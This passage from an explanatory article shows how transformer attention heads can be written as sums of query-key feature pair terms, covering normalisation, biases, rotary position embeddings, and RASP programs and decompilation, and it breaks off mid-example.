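# How attention heads combine pairs of variables into new representations in transformers

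## What an attention head does

An attention head is a part of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each piece of text in its input, and attention heads move information between these vectors. A head compares pairs of positions in the text, turns the comparisons into weights, and uses the weights to combine information from those positions. The number of heads ranges from a few dozen in small models to thousands in large ones. Researchers who study how these models work want to be able to say what a particular head computes.

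The lamb is meat in "She liked the marinated lamb" and an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb", and only the adjective determines which meaning applies. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used sentence pairs like this to find heads that read from the adjective when the model processes "lamb". Most of the work remains after finding such a head. We still need to determine what the head compared at the two positions, what it selected, and what new information it made available to the next layer at "lamb".

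### From tokens to a prediction

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one, called its embedding. The lookup ignores context, so "lamb" starts with the same vector in both sentences. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used vectors of 512 numbers and added to each embedding a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence.

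The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-3 has 12 and the largest has 96, according to a chapter in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025). Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. The heads and the MLP each compute something from the vector and add the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream at a position equals the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added there, and what a layer adds stays until a later component cancels it.

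A statement such as "the head attends to 'marinated'" means that the head reads the vector at that position. A few layers up, that vector may also hold information about "She" and "liked". Near the top of the stack, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, the vector usually represents the next token more than the current one.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which yields one number (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so the probabilities are positive and sum to one.

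### One head, step by step

For simplicity, we treat each word as one token and follow a single head as it updates the position of "lamb". This is the query position, and the positions the head can read from are the key positions.

The head has three learned matrices, and with them it makes three shorter vectors from the residual stream $x$ at each position, usually after a normalisation step that puts $x$ on a standard scale.

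The query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ represents position $i$ when it attends, and the key $k_j = W_K x_j$ represents position $j$ as one it could attend to. The value $v_j = W_V x_j$ holds the information the head copies from $j$ if $i$ attends to it. In the 2017 model, each of these vectors had 64 numbers, compared with 512 in the residual stream.

Next the head computes an attention score for each pair, the dot product of query and key divided by the square root of their length $d_k$:

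$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results, so it is large when they point in similar directions. Vaswani and colleagues divide it by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because, if the entries of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$. With 64 entries, its standard deviation is 8, and dividing by 8 brings it back to 1. They suspected that without this division, scores would grow so large that softmax would put nearly all the weight on one position, leaving almost no gradient for training.

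A language model must predict each token from the ones before it, so the head also applies a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. Softmax then turns the remaining scores into the attention pattern, a set of weights that sum to one. The scores in this table are invented, but a real head does the same arithmetic.

| Position read from | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight |
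|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| liked | 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| the | 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| marinated | 3 | 20.1 | 0.78 |
| lamb | 1 | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| the full stop (masked) | −∞ | 0 | 0 |

The head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. Here, the sum consists mostly of the value vector from "marinated", with small amounts of the others. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the sum back to the full dimension of the residual stream, and the head adds this output to the vector at "lamb". The next component receives the updated vector.

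All query positions go through these steps at the same time. If the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of all positions, the standard attention formula covers everything from the scores to the weighted sum:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The meaning of "score" varies between papers. Jurafsky and Martin use it for the number before softmax, while Rivière and Trott use "attention score" for the weight after softmax. The two can behave quite differently, because a weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions.

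The mask prevents the vector at each position from using words that come later. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was too tired" or "too wide". The word that settles what "it" refers to comes after "it", so the vector at "it" can't take that word into account, though vectors at later positions can. For the same reason, Rivière and Trott tested only nouns preceded by their modifier and left out the verbs in their dataset, whose meaning depends on words that follow ("broke the promise").

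### Where information crosses between positions

The MLP in each layer applies the same weights to each position's vector separately and adds its output at that same position, so it cannot bring information from "marinated" to "lamb". Normalisation also works on one vector at a time. Attention is the only part of the network that takes input from other positions. If the vector at "lamb" in some layer differs between the two example sentences, some head in that layer or an earlier one must have brought the difference there. An MLP can then use this information, for instance by combining "lamb" with "marinated" into something like "meat dish".

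Elhage and colleagues illustrate the point with a model that has no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it cannot use any word before the current one, because information from those words never reaches the position where the model makes its prediction.

The heads within a layer all read the same input, so none of them can use what another head in that layer has just written. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) describes the layer in a way that makes this independence less obvious, because it joins the outputs of eight heads end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that the result is exactly the same if the matrix is cut into one block per head, each head's output is multiplied by its own block, and the products are added. We can therefore study what one head writes by itself. This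 doesn't show whether the model needs that head, since another head may attend to the same token and do the same job.

### Where the pairwise view came from

Before the transformer, translation systems added attention to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and kept the attention, mainly to improve speed and training. Attention connects any two positions in one step, however far apart they are, and the computations for different positions can run in parallel. However, it compares every pair of positions, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. Vaswani and colleagues mention interpretability only as a possible side benefit, noting that individual heads seemed to perform different tasks.

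The 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues turned this design into a method of analysis. They observed that the choice of positions to read from is separable from what the head moves once it reads there. Queries and keys enter only into the choice, and values and the output matrix only into the carrying. A head thus comes apart into two pieces, each with a matrix of its own: the QK matrix for choosing and the OV matrix for carrying. (A parallel line of work, around a small programming language named RASP, treats the choosing part as a selector, a yes-or-no rule on pairs of positions.)

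Their examples came mostly from models with one or two layers and no MLPs, where a head can be described by the pairs of tokens it matches. In a deep model, the vectors at both positions hold much more than the token, so token pairs are not enough to describe what the head compares. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model, as sums over pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. A 2026 post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online series where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, applies the same method to a head active in rhyming verse. From the second token of "gleam", this head attends to the line break after "dream".

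### Variables and features

A variable is something about a token or its context that the model represents, such as "is a fruit" or "number of characters since the last line break". A feature is a direction in the residual stream that an analyst takes to stand for a variable or one of its values. The feature's activation measures how strongly it is present at a given position. In this view, the residual stream is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its activation.

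That picture is a hypothesis with a fair amount of support. In word embeddings, for example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near the one for "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) defend the hypothesis in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but admit that they find "feature" hard to define. Of the three definitions they consider, they lean towards a property for which a sufficiently large network would have a dedicated neuron. Nobody can check this directly, so in practice a feature is whatever direction a method finds and a person can interpret.

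The same paper explains why the directions are hard to find. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but many more that are almost at right angles. Superposition is the use of these slightly overlapping directions to store more features than there are dimensions. In one experiment, the researchers trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest, but when each was rarely active, it stored more than two by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours. An attention head that responds to one feature will therefore also respond slightly to unrelated ones. The paper notes that it is unclear how far results from such small networks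 apply to real ones.

Researchers usually separate the features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. In *Sparse Autoencoders*, Sankaran (2026) describes how an SAE approximates each activation vector as a constant plus a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A person or another model then looks at the texts on which a direction is active and gives it a label such as "name of an aunt or uncle". The approximation always leaves some error, and the labels are interpretations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) nonetheless describe SAEs as a valuable tool. SAEs also take a lot of compute. *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations* presents a less compute-intensive method, which finds interpretable directions from statistical regularities in the activations without training a large dictionary.

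### Rank and interventions

A head reads only a small part of the residual stream. If its queries and keys each have 64 entries, the matrix it uses to compare positions has a rank of at most 64, meaning that it uses at most 64 independent directions of the stream, whether the stream has 512 dimensions or 10,000. According to Elhage and colleagues, heads commonly have 64 or 128 dimensions, typically between a tenth and a hundredth of the number in the stream.

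A single kind of match may need far fewer. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) breaks a head's comparison into low-rank pieces and traces high scores to query and key features that align within them. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, the prompt mentions an Aunt Mary Sue and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", and the model supplies "Sue". In the heads involved, a "Mary" feature at the query position matches a "token after 'Mary'" feature at the key position, and a "name of aunt or uncle" feature matches itself at the two positions. The cross terms contribute little, so the comparison has a rank of at least two. Kamath and colleagues warn that this account dramatically simplifies everything that contributes to the score.

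Matches like these are only correlations. To test whether they affect the model's behavior, researchers change an internal quantity and measure what happens to the attention or the output. In a simpler prompt about an Aunt Sally, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the calculation of attention scores in a chosen set of heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

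The lamb sentences show why such tests are necessary. In Pythia-14M, a very small open model, Rivière and Trott found a head in layer 3 that put an average weight of 0.76 on the disambiguating adjective. In all of these sentences the adjective comes directly before the noun, so the head could have been attending to it either because it fixes the noun's meaning or because it is the previous token. When Rivière and Trott inserted a filler, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the head mostly attended to "of". It therefore follows the previous token, with some extra weight for adjectives in the original sentences. Another head in the same layer still attended to the adjective when the filler separated it from the noun.

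Rivière and Trott also tested whether these two heads matter by setting their query and key matrices to zero. People had judged how related two uses of a word are, and the test measured how much of the variation in those judgments the model's vectors for the word could explain. The intact small model explains about 15%. Disabling either head, or both, lowered this share by about 3 percentage points more than disabling other heads in the same layer. In the larger Pythia-410M, which explains about 52%, disabling the six most promising heads lowered the share by an average of 0.1 points more across layers than disabling comparison heads, and made no detectable difference in the best layer. Rivière and Trott suggest that this is because the larger model's 384 heads overlap in what they do.

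So in the small model, a head that compares little more than position still helps to separate the two meanings of "lamb". Anything the model has learned about marinated things being food is probably in the values that the head carries or in the MLPs that process "lamb" afterwards.

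## Writing a head as a sum over pairs

An attention score is a single number, so it doesn't show whether the head matched an adjective, a previous token or something else. But we can split the score into a sum in which each term corresponds to one thing represented at the query position and one at the key position. The head's output splits in a similar way.

### The score depends on one matrix

Start from the formula for the score and substitute the definitions of the query and the key:

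$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{x_i^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The two weight matrices are now next to each other, so we can multiply them into one, the QK matrix $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$. This lets Elhage and colleagues write the attention pattern without mentioning queries or keys, though they say that running a model this way would be horribly inefficient. For example, with 512 dimensions in the residual stream and 64 in the head, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have 32,768 entries each, while their product has 262,144.

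The decomposition depends on the score being a bilinear function of the two residual-stream vectors, meaning that it is linear in each one while the other stays fixed. If $x_j$ is the sum of two vectors, the score is the sum of the scores each would get alone.

Only the product of the two matrices matters. Take any invertible 64-by-64 matrix $M$, replace $W_Q$ with $MW_Q$, and replace $W_K$ with $(M^T)^{-1}W_K$. Every query and every key changes, but the scores do not:

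$$(MW_Q)^T (M^T)^{-1} W_K = W_Q^T M^T (M^T)^{-1} W_K = W_Q^T W_K$$

An explanation based on, say, the 17th entry of the query vector therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Directions in the residual stream don't depend on this choice, because $M$ doesn't change them.

This product has rank at most 64 because the head's queries and keys have only 64 dimensions. On the query side, at least 448 of the 512 independent directions can therefore be added to $x_i$ without changing any score. The same holds on the key side, though the directions may differ.

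This limits the number of separate directions, not the number of features, because features can overlap. Lee and colleagues trained single heads with 8 or 16 dimensions to find the position that matched the query on two variables. The heads kept the variables apart when both fitted into the available dimensions, but parts of one variable began to interact with parts of the other when they didn't fit. In Meta's open model Llama 3.1-8B, they also studied heads that pick out the items of a requested category from a list, and found that a category such as "fruits" took up one dimension of the comparison. Matching on the identity of a named object usually took nine or ten. At those rates, a head with 64 dimensions has room for dozens of category matches but only six or seven identity matches before they have to overlap.

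### Multiplying out

Now write each residual-stream vector as a sum of features, using a sparse autoencoder:

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\, d_a + b + e_i$$

Here $d_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, $f_a(i)$ is its activation at position $i$, $b$ is the autoencoder's constant vector, and $e_i$ is its error. Substituting this on both sides and multiplying out gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\sqrt{d_k}\; s_{ij} ={} & \sum_a \sum_c f_a(i)\, f_c(j)\; d_a^T W_{QK}\, d_c \\
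& + \sum_a f_a(i)\; d_a^T W_{QK}\,(b + e_j) \\
& + \sum_c f_c(j)\; (b + e_i)^T W_{QK}\, d_c \\
& + (b + e_i)^T W_{QK}\,(b + e_j)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line pairs features with features. The other lines contain the pairs that involve a constant or an error. Each product of one query-side component and one key-side component is a pair term, and the pair terms add up to the score exactly. If 50 features are active at each position, each vector has 52 components and the score has 52² = 2,704 pair terms, of which 2,500 are between features. (QK attribution, which ranks these terms by size on real prompts, has its own section.)

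*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) derives the same expansion but leaves out the error, so its terms add up to the score of the reconstructed vectors rather than the true score. Kamath and colleagues keep the error as one more component. This is safer because readers can see when most of a score comes from error terms, in which case the list of features explains little.

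The term for a pair of features is the product of three numbers. Two are the features' activations, which depend on the prompt. The third, $d_a^T W_{QK} d_c$, depends only on directions and weights, so we can compute it without running the model on any text. Liu and Deng do this for every pair of features in an autoencoder and every head in the next layer. The table shows which matches a head can respond to. We still need the activations on a particular prompt to learn which matches produced a score there.

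The sum is exact for any set of directions, even random ones, as long as the error term absorbs the difference. It is also exact for other components, such as the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs or pieces of the weight matrices, which a later section covers. Showing that a particular set of features is meaningful therefore takes other evidence, such as interventions.

### What the head writes

Let $A_{ij}$ be the attention weights. Since multiplying by a matrix is linear, we can move $W_O$ inside the weighted sum of value vectors:

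$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The OV matrix, like the QK matrix, has a rank of at most the head dimension, and again only the product matters. With features in place of $x_j$, the output becomes

$$h_i = \sum_j \sum_c A_{ij}\, f_c(j)\, W_{OV}\, d_c + \text{(constant and error terms)}$$

The vector at the query position affects the output only through the weights $A_{ij}$, unless the position attends to itself and so is also one of the key positions. Elhage and colleagues point out that if several positions attend to the same token by the same amount, that token has the same effect at each of them. A head therefore cannot retrieve different properties of a word for different kinds of query unless the weights differ.

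To measure how strongly key feature $c$ promotes a feature $t$ in the next layer, we take the dot product of $c$'s contribution with the direction of $t$, which gives $A_{ij}\, f_c(j)\; d_t^T W_{OV}\, d_c$. Kamath and colleagues multiply this by the activation of $t$ and call the result the head's loading on the link between the two features. They use this loading to identify which heads carried the information, and therefore which heads' scores to expand.

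### An apple, a car and "the"

Suppose the feature "seeks a fruit" is active at the query position, and the key positions hold "red apple", "blue car" and "the". For simplicity, each phrase takes up one position and every active feature has activation 1. After division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the interaction between "seeks a fruit" and "fruit" is 3, the interaction between "seeks a fruit" and "red" is 0.5, and all other interactions are 0. The OV matrix copies only colours.

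| Key position | "Fruit" term | "Red" term | Score | Weight | Weight without the "fruit" term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red apple | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.943 | 0.45 |
| blue car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.27 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.27 |

Softmax turns a score of 3.5 into $e^{3.5} \approx 33.1$ and each score of 0 into 1, so the apple gets 33.1/35.1 of the weight. The head writes 0.943 of "red" and 0.028 of "blue". It doesn't write "fruit", even though that feature had the most influence on where the head attended. The head would therefore seem to be about colour to someone who saw only its output, but about fruit to someone who saw only its scores.

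Without the "fruit" term, the apple's score is 0.5 and the output is 0.45 of "red" and 0.27 of "blue". The term made up six sevenths of the score, but removing it only about halves the apple's weight. Adding the smaller term, 0.5 for "red", raises the apple's weight by about 0.03 if the "fruit" term is present and by about 0.12 if it is absent. Pair terms add up in the score, but because of the softmax, their effects on the weight do not.

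The example has two pair terms, but its QK matrix only needs to have rank one because both terms share a query feature. The head compares "seeks a fruit" with a single key direction, which is mostly "fruit" with a little "red" mixed in. The expansion looks the same under two possible explanations for the "red" term. Training may have added "red" to the key direction because red things are often fruit. Or the head may respond to "fruit" alone, and the directions for "red" and "fruit" may overlap slightly in the residual stream. A cosine of 1/6 between them would be enough to produce the 0.5.

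### Which steps are exact

Two steps in a head are nonlinear, and both become linear if we measure a quantity on the prompt and then hold it fixed.

| Step | Type | What we must hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing $x$ as features, constant and error | Exact, because the error is defined as the remainder | Nothing |
| Normalising $x$ before the head reads it | Nonlinear | The scale of each vector |
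| Computing the score | Exact and bilinear | Nothing |
| Softmax | Nonlinear | The attention weights |
| Averaging and applying $W_{OV}$ | Exact and linear in the key-side vectors | Nothing more |

Elhage and colleagues describe the second kind of freezing as a thought experiment in which we run the model twice. We record all attention patterns in the first run and reuse them in the second instead of computing new ones. If the model has no MLPs and we ignore normalisation, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

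*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends this to Gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model with MLPs. It replaces each MLP with a sparse substitute and freezes the substitute's nonlinearities, the attention patterns and the normalisation factors. The model is then linear around the given prompt, so the effect of one feature on another is easy to calculate. But this method takes the attention patterns as given. Kamath and colleagues report that this made the resulting graphs useless for many prompts, because the main question was why a head attended where it did.

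### Normalisation

So far $x$ has been the vector that the head reads, which in most models is a normalised version of the residual stream. Layer normalisation, a common form, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds a learned vector. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, and the learned parts can be merged into the weights and biases that follow. Only the division is nonlinear, because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector.

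Let $x$ now stand for the residual stream before normalisation, and let $\widetilde{W}_{QK}$ be the QK matrix with the linear parts merged in. Then

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^T\, \widetilde{W}_{QK}\, x_j}{\sigma_i\, \sigma_j \sqrt{d_k}} + \text{(bias terms)}$$

If we measure $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ on a given prompt and hold them fixed, the pair terms again add up to the correct score. All terms between features at the same two positions share the same factor, so normalisation cannot change their order. It does affect comparisons between key positions, since each has its own $\sigma_j$. Removing a feature from the residual stream changes $\sigma$, which slightly changes every other term, so deleting one term from the sum is not quite the same as removing the feature from the model.

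An analysis based on weights alone has no prompt from which to compute $\sigma$, so Liu and Deng normalise each feature's direction as if it were the only thing in the stream. To test this, they compared the resulting feature rankings with those from no normalisation, in 128 heads of Gemma-2-9B. The average rank correlation at each layer they sampled was between 0.90 and 0.99 for queries and between 0.88 and 0.98 for keys. The order of the features therefore hardly depends on the choice between these two methods, but neither matches the normalisation that the model performs on real text.

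Their interventions are better evidence because they involved running the real model. Liu and Deng used the weights to identify features that should concentrate a head's attention on a few keys, then removed those features while the model processed a prompt. This changed the head's attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing comparison features of similar size, depending on the model and layer. For features that should attract attention as keys, the ratio was between 9 and 37.

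### Bias terms

Some models, including GPT-2 and Pythia, add a learned constant to every query and every key. Multiplying out then gives four terms:

$$(W_Q x_i + b_Q)^T (W_K x_j + b_K) = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j + b_Q^T W_K x_j + x_i^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T b_K$$

The last two terms don't depend on $j$, so they shift all the scores of a query position by the same amount. Softmax cancels this shift, so the terms don't affect where the head attends, however large they are. The second term does affect it, because it raises or lowers the score of a key position based on the content there, regardless of the query.

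The constant $b$ from the autoencoder can have the same effect. In the Aunt Mary Sue prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that the query-side bias interacted with general name features, which suggests that these heads favor names whatever the query is. In a multiple-choice question, other heads similarly favored features for correct answers.

### Rotary position embeddings

In the formulas above, $i$ and $j$ only label positions, and the distance between them has no effect. The original transformer added position vectors to the residual stream, so they appeared in ordinary pair terms. Most current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE) instead. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes RoPE as the most common strategy for both standard attention and grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values.

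RoPE divides the entries of each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It rotates the query's point by an angle proportional to the query's position, and the key's point by an angle proportional to the key's position. In a single plane, a rotation by the angle $\phi$ is the matrix

$$R(\phi) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\phi & -\sin\phi \\ \sin\phi & \cos\phi \end{pmatrix}$$

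Transposing a rotation reverses it, and two rotations in a row add their angles, so the dot product becomes

$$\big(R(i\theta)\,q\big)^T \big(R(j\theta)\,k\big) = q^T R(-i\theta)\, R(j\theta)\, k = q^T R\big((j-i)\theta\big)\, k$$

*Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) explains that the dot product of two rotated vectors depends only on the offset $j - i$, even though each vector depends on its absolute position. The planes turn at different speeds, and the classic choice for plane $r$ is $\theta_r = 10000^{-2r/d_k}$, with $r$ starting from 0. In a head with 64 dimensions, the fastest of the 32 planes completes a turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 47,000.

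If $R_{j-i}$ is the matrix with all these rotations along its diagonal, the score and its pair terms are

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^T\, W_Q^T R_{j-i} W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \text{pair term} = \frac{f_a(i)\, f_c(j)\; d_a^T\, W_Q^T R_{j-i} W_K\, d_c}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Papers use different sign conventions, so it helps to check the signs before comparing results. For example, *CRoPE* (2026) uses the transpose of the rotation for $i - j$, which equals the rotation for $j - i$.

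The head now has a different QK matrix for each offset. Each still has a rank of at most $d_k$, and all of them read from the same directions of the residual stream. The offset changes how strongly a query direction pairs with a key direction. In one plane, a query part and a key part that are at an angle $\phi$ to each other contribute

$$|q|\,|k| \cos\big(\phi + (j-i)\theta\big)$$

A pair term is therefore a sum of up to 32 cosine waves in the offset. A term that comes mostly from the slow planes is about the same at any distance within a few hundred tokens. If it comes mostly from the fast ones, the same two features can raise the score at one distance and lower it a few tokens further away. The OV matrix doesn't change, because RoPE doesn't modify the values.

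Kamath and colleagues caution that this position information is not in the residual stream, so no feature represents it. Computing pair terms with the plain product $W_Q^T W_K$ in such a model will give the wrong strengths. According to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods*, the keys that models cache while generating text are already rotated, so applying the rotation again would count it twice.

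Rotation also changes what the bias terms do. The term $b_Q^T R_{j-i} b_K$ depends only on distance, so it no longer cancels in softmax. A head can use it to favour the previous token, whatever that token is. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found something close to this in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split the query and key matrices into simple pieces and calculated how strongly each pair of pieces interacts at each offset. One query piece mattered on 97% of tokens and one key piece on nearly 100%, so they acted almost like constants. Their interaction was strong at short distances and weak or negative further away. Removing this query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces made no distinguishable difference.

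The same query piece also interacted with a key piece that responds to punctuation, newlines and some common words, and this interaction was strongest at longer distances. For other pairs, distance hardly mattered. One feature description for the query and one for the key would miss these differences, so an account of a match in a model with RoPE should include the distances at which it works.

### Folding position and bias into the vectors

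A separate QK matrix for every offset is inconvenient for methods that analyse the matrix itself. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid this by changing the vectors and leaving the matrix alone. In the notation used here, they replace the query-side and key-side vectors with

$$\tilde{x}_i = W_Q^{+} R_i\,(W_Q x_i + b_Q), \qquad \tilde{y}_j = W_K^{+} R_j\,(W_K x_j + b_K)$$

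where $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$ and $W_Q^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W_Q$, a matrix for which $W_Q W_Q^{+}$ is the identity. Multiplying $\tilde{x}_i$ by $W_Q$ gives exactly the rotated query with its bias, and the same goes for the key. The score is then

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\tilde{x}_i^T\, W_{QK}\, \tilde{y}_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

with one fixed QK matrix per head. In a model without biases, $b_Q$ and $b_K$ are zero, and in a model without RoPE the rotations are the identity.

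The method requires $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to have full rank, since otherwise some rotated queries or keys would have no matching vector in the residual stream. Each matrix should also have a low condition number (the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest), because rounding errors grow as a matrix gets closer to losing rank. Franco and colleagues found condition numbers below 1,000, and usually much lower, in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, which is low enough for an accurate calculation.

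In a model with RoPE, folding makes the vectors harder to interpret. Each position needs one vector for when it attends and another for when other positions attend to it. A feature's direction also depends on its position, so "fruit" at position 5 and "fruit" at position 50 have different directions. Folding is still reasonable for a method that needs a single matrix per head, such as one based on singular vectors. The formula with the explicit rotation is easier to use for studying how a match between two features changes with distance.

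## What one layer of pairwise selection can and cannot compute

An attention score compares one query position with one key position at a time. Some computations are easy under this restriction and others are impossible, so we can rule out some explanations of a head before running any experiment.

### Heads as small programs

The programming language RASP allows only the kinds of operations a transformer can carry out. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed it around two instructions. "Select" applies a test to every pair of positions and records the true or false results in a table called a selector. "Aggregate" takes a selector and a list of values, one per position, and gives each query position the average of the values it selected. All other instructions work on each position separately, as an MLP does. A selector is an idealised attention pattern,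 in which every selected position has the same weight and every other position has none.

Suppose we want to count how often each letter occurs in "hello". The selector is easy to write, since each position should select all positions with the same letter. But a head averages, and this loses the count. Each "l" selects two positions that both hold "l", and their average is "l", just as it would be for a single one. The solution is to put a marker (§) at the beginning of the text and let every position select it too:

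```
same  = select(tokens, tokens, ==) or select(tokens, "§", ==)
share = aggregate(same, 1 if tokens == "§" else 0)
count = 1/share - 1
```

| Letter | Selected positions | Average (share) | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | §, h | 1/2 | 1 |
| e | §, e | 1/2 | 1 |
| l | §, l, l | 1/3 | 2 |
| o | §, o | 1/2 | 1 |

The marker's share of the attention shrinks as a letter selects more positions, and an MLP can turn this share into a count. Without the marker, the program needs a second head. Heads in trained models often attend to the first token or to separators. Some researchers have suggested that such heads are doing nothing, but Weiss and colleagues point out that they could also be counting.

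In this program, the count for the first "l" includes the second. A language model with a causal mask can't include later tokens, so the first "l" would get a count of 1. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) defines a restricted version of RASP for such models, called RASP-L.

### From programs to weights and back

A RASP program gives a number of layers and heads that is enough for a task. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted size on eight tasks, and the best models scored above 99.5% on seven of them. Average accuracy on reversing a text fell from 99.9% to 23.1% with one layer instead of two. Sorting accuracy was still 99.0% with one layer fewer than the program needed. The model seemed to use a different method, counting each token of a small alphabet and working out the sorted order from the counts. So even if a program solves a task and has the right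 size, the model may use a different method.

*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, so researchers can test interpretability methods on models whose algorithm they already know. But these models are not much like trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they use only hard attention, which selects positions outright, and often have more layers than they need. In 2023, Friedman, Wettig and Chen instead trained transformers under constraints that guarantee they can be converted into programs. This method works only for models trained under those constraints.

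Recovering a program from a normally trained transformer is harder. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did this for small GPT-2-style models in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They use a dialect of RASP with softmax, so the selectors hold scores instead of true and false. Each first-layer head becomes four selectors, one for each pair term of the score, because the query and the key can each contribute a token or a position.

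If a linear operation can replace layer normalisation, this translation is exact, but the program grows exponentially with the number of layers. A four-layer model for finding the most frequent character in a text became a program of 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues then removed every part that had little effect on the predictions and replaced the remaining matrices with simple rules where they could, which left three lines. The program for a one-layer model also shrank to three lines, from 56.

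Huang and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if the program's predictions matched the model's on at least 90% of inputs. They trained models on texts of up to about 50 tokens and checked whether the models still worked on texts of 51 to 150.

| Type of task | Model works on longer texts | Tasks | Programs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
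| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

In several of these programs, the heads select very little. To find the most frequent character, a head attends equally to all positions, and the resulting average contains the frequency of each character. A program for checking nested brackets also attends equally to all positions, and the MLP then compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The sorting program relies mainly on the attention scores, which are highest for numbers slightly larger than the one at the query position. The MLP then picks the strongest candidate.

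All of these models were small, and each learned a single artificial task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, though parts of one might be.

### Any table of pairwise effects

RASP shows what a head can do by example. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, prove a general result. Suppose each position $i$ holds an entity of some type $t_i$ from a finite set $S$. The number $f(\alpha,\beta)$ is the strength of the effect that type $\beta$ has on type $\alpha$, and the vector $w_\beta$ describes what kind of effect it is. An aggregate pairwise interaction function adds up these effects:

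$$y_i = \sum_j f(t_i, t_j)\, w_{t_j}$$

For example, let the types be rock, paper and scissors. Set $f$ to 1 if the first type beats the second, −1 if it loses and 0 if they are the same, and let every $w$ be 1. Then $y_i$ is wins minus losses when the entity at position $i$ plays all the others. In the sequence "rock, scissors, scissors, paper", rock gets $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$.

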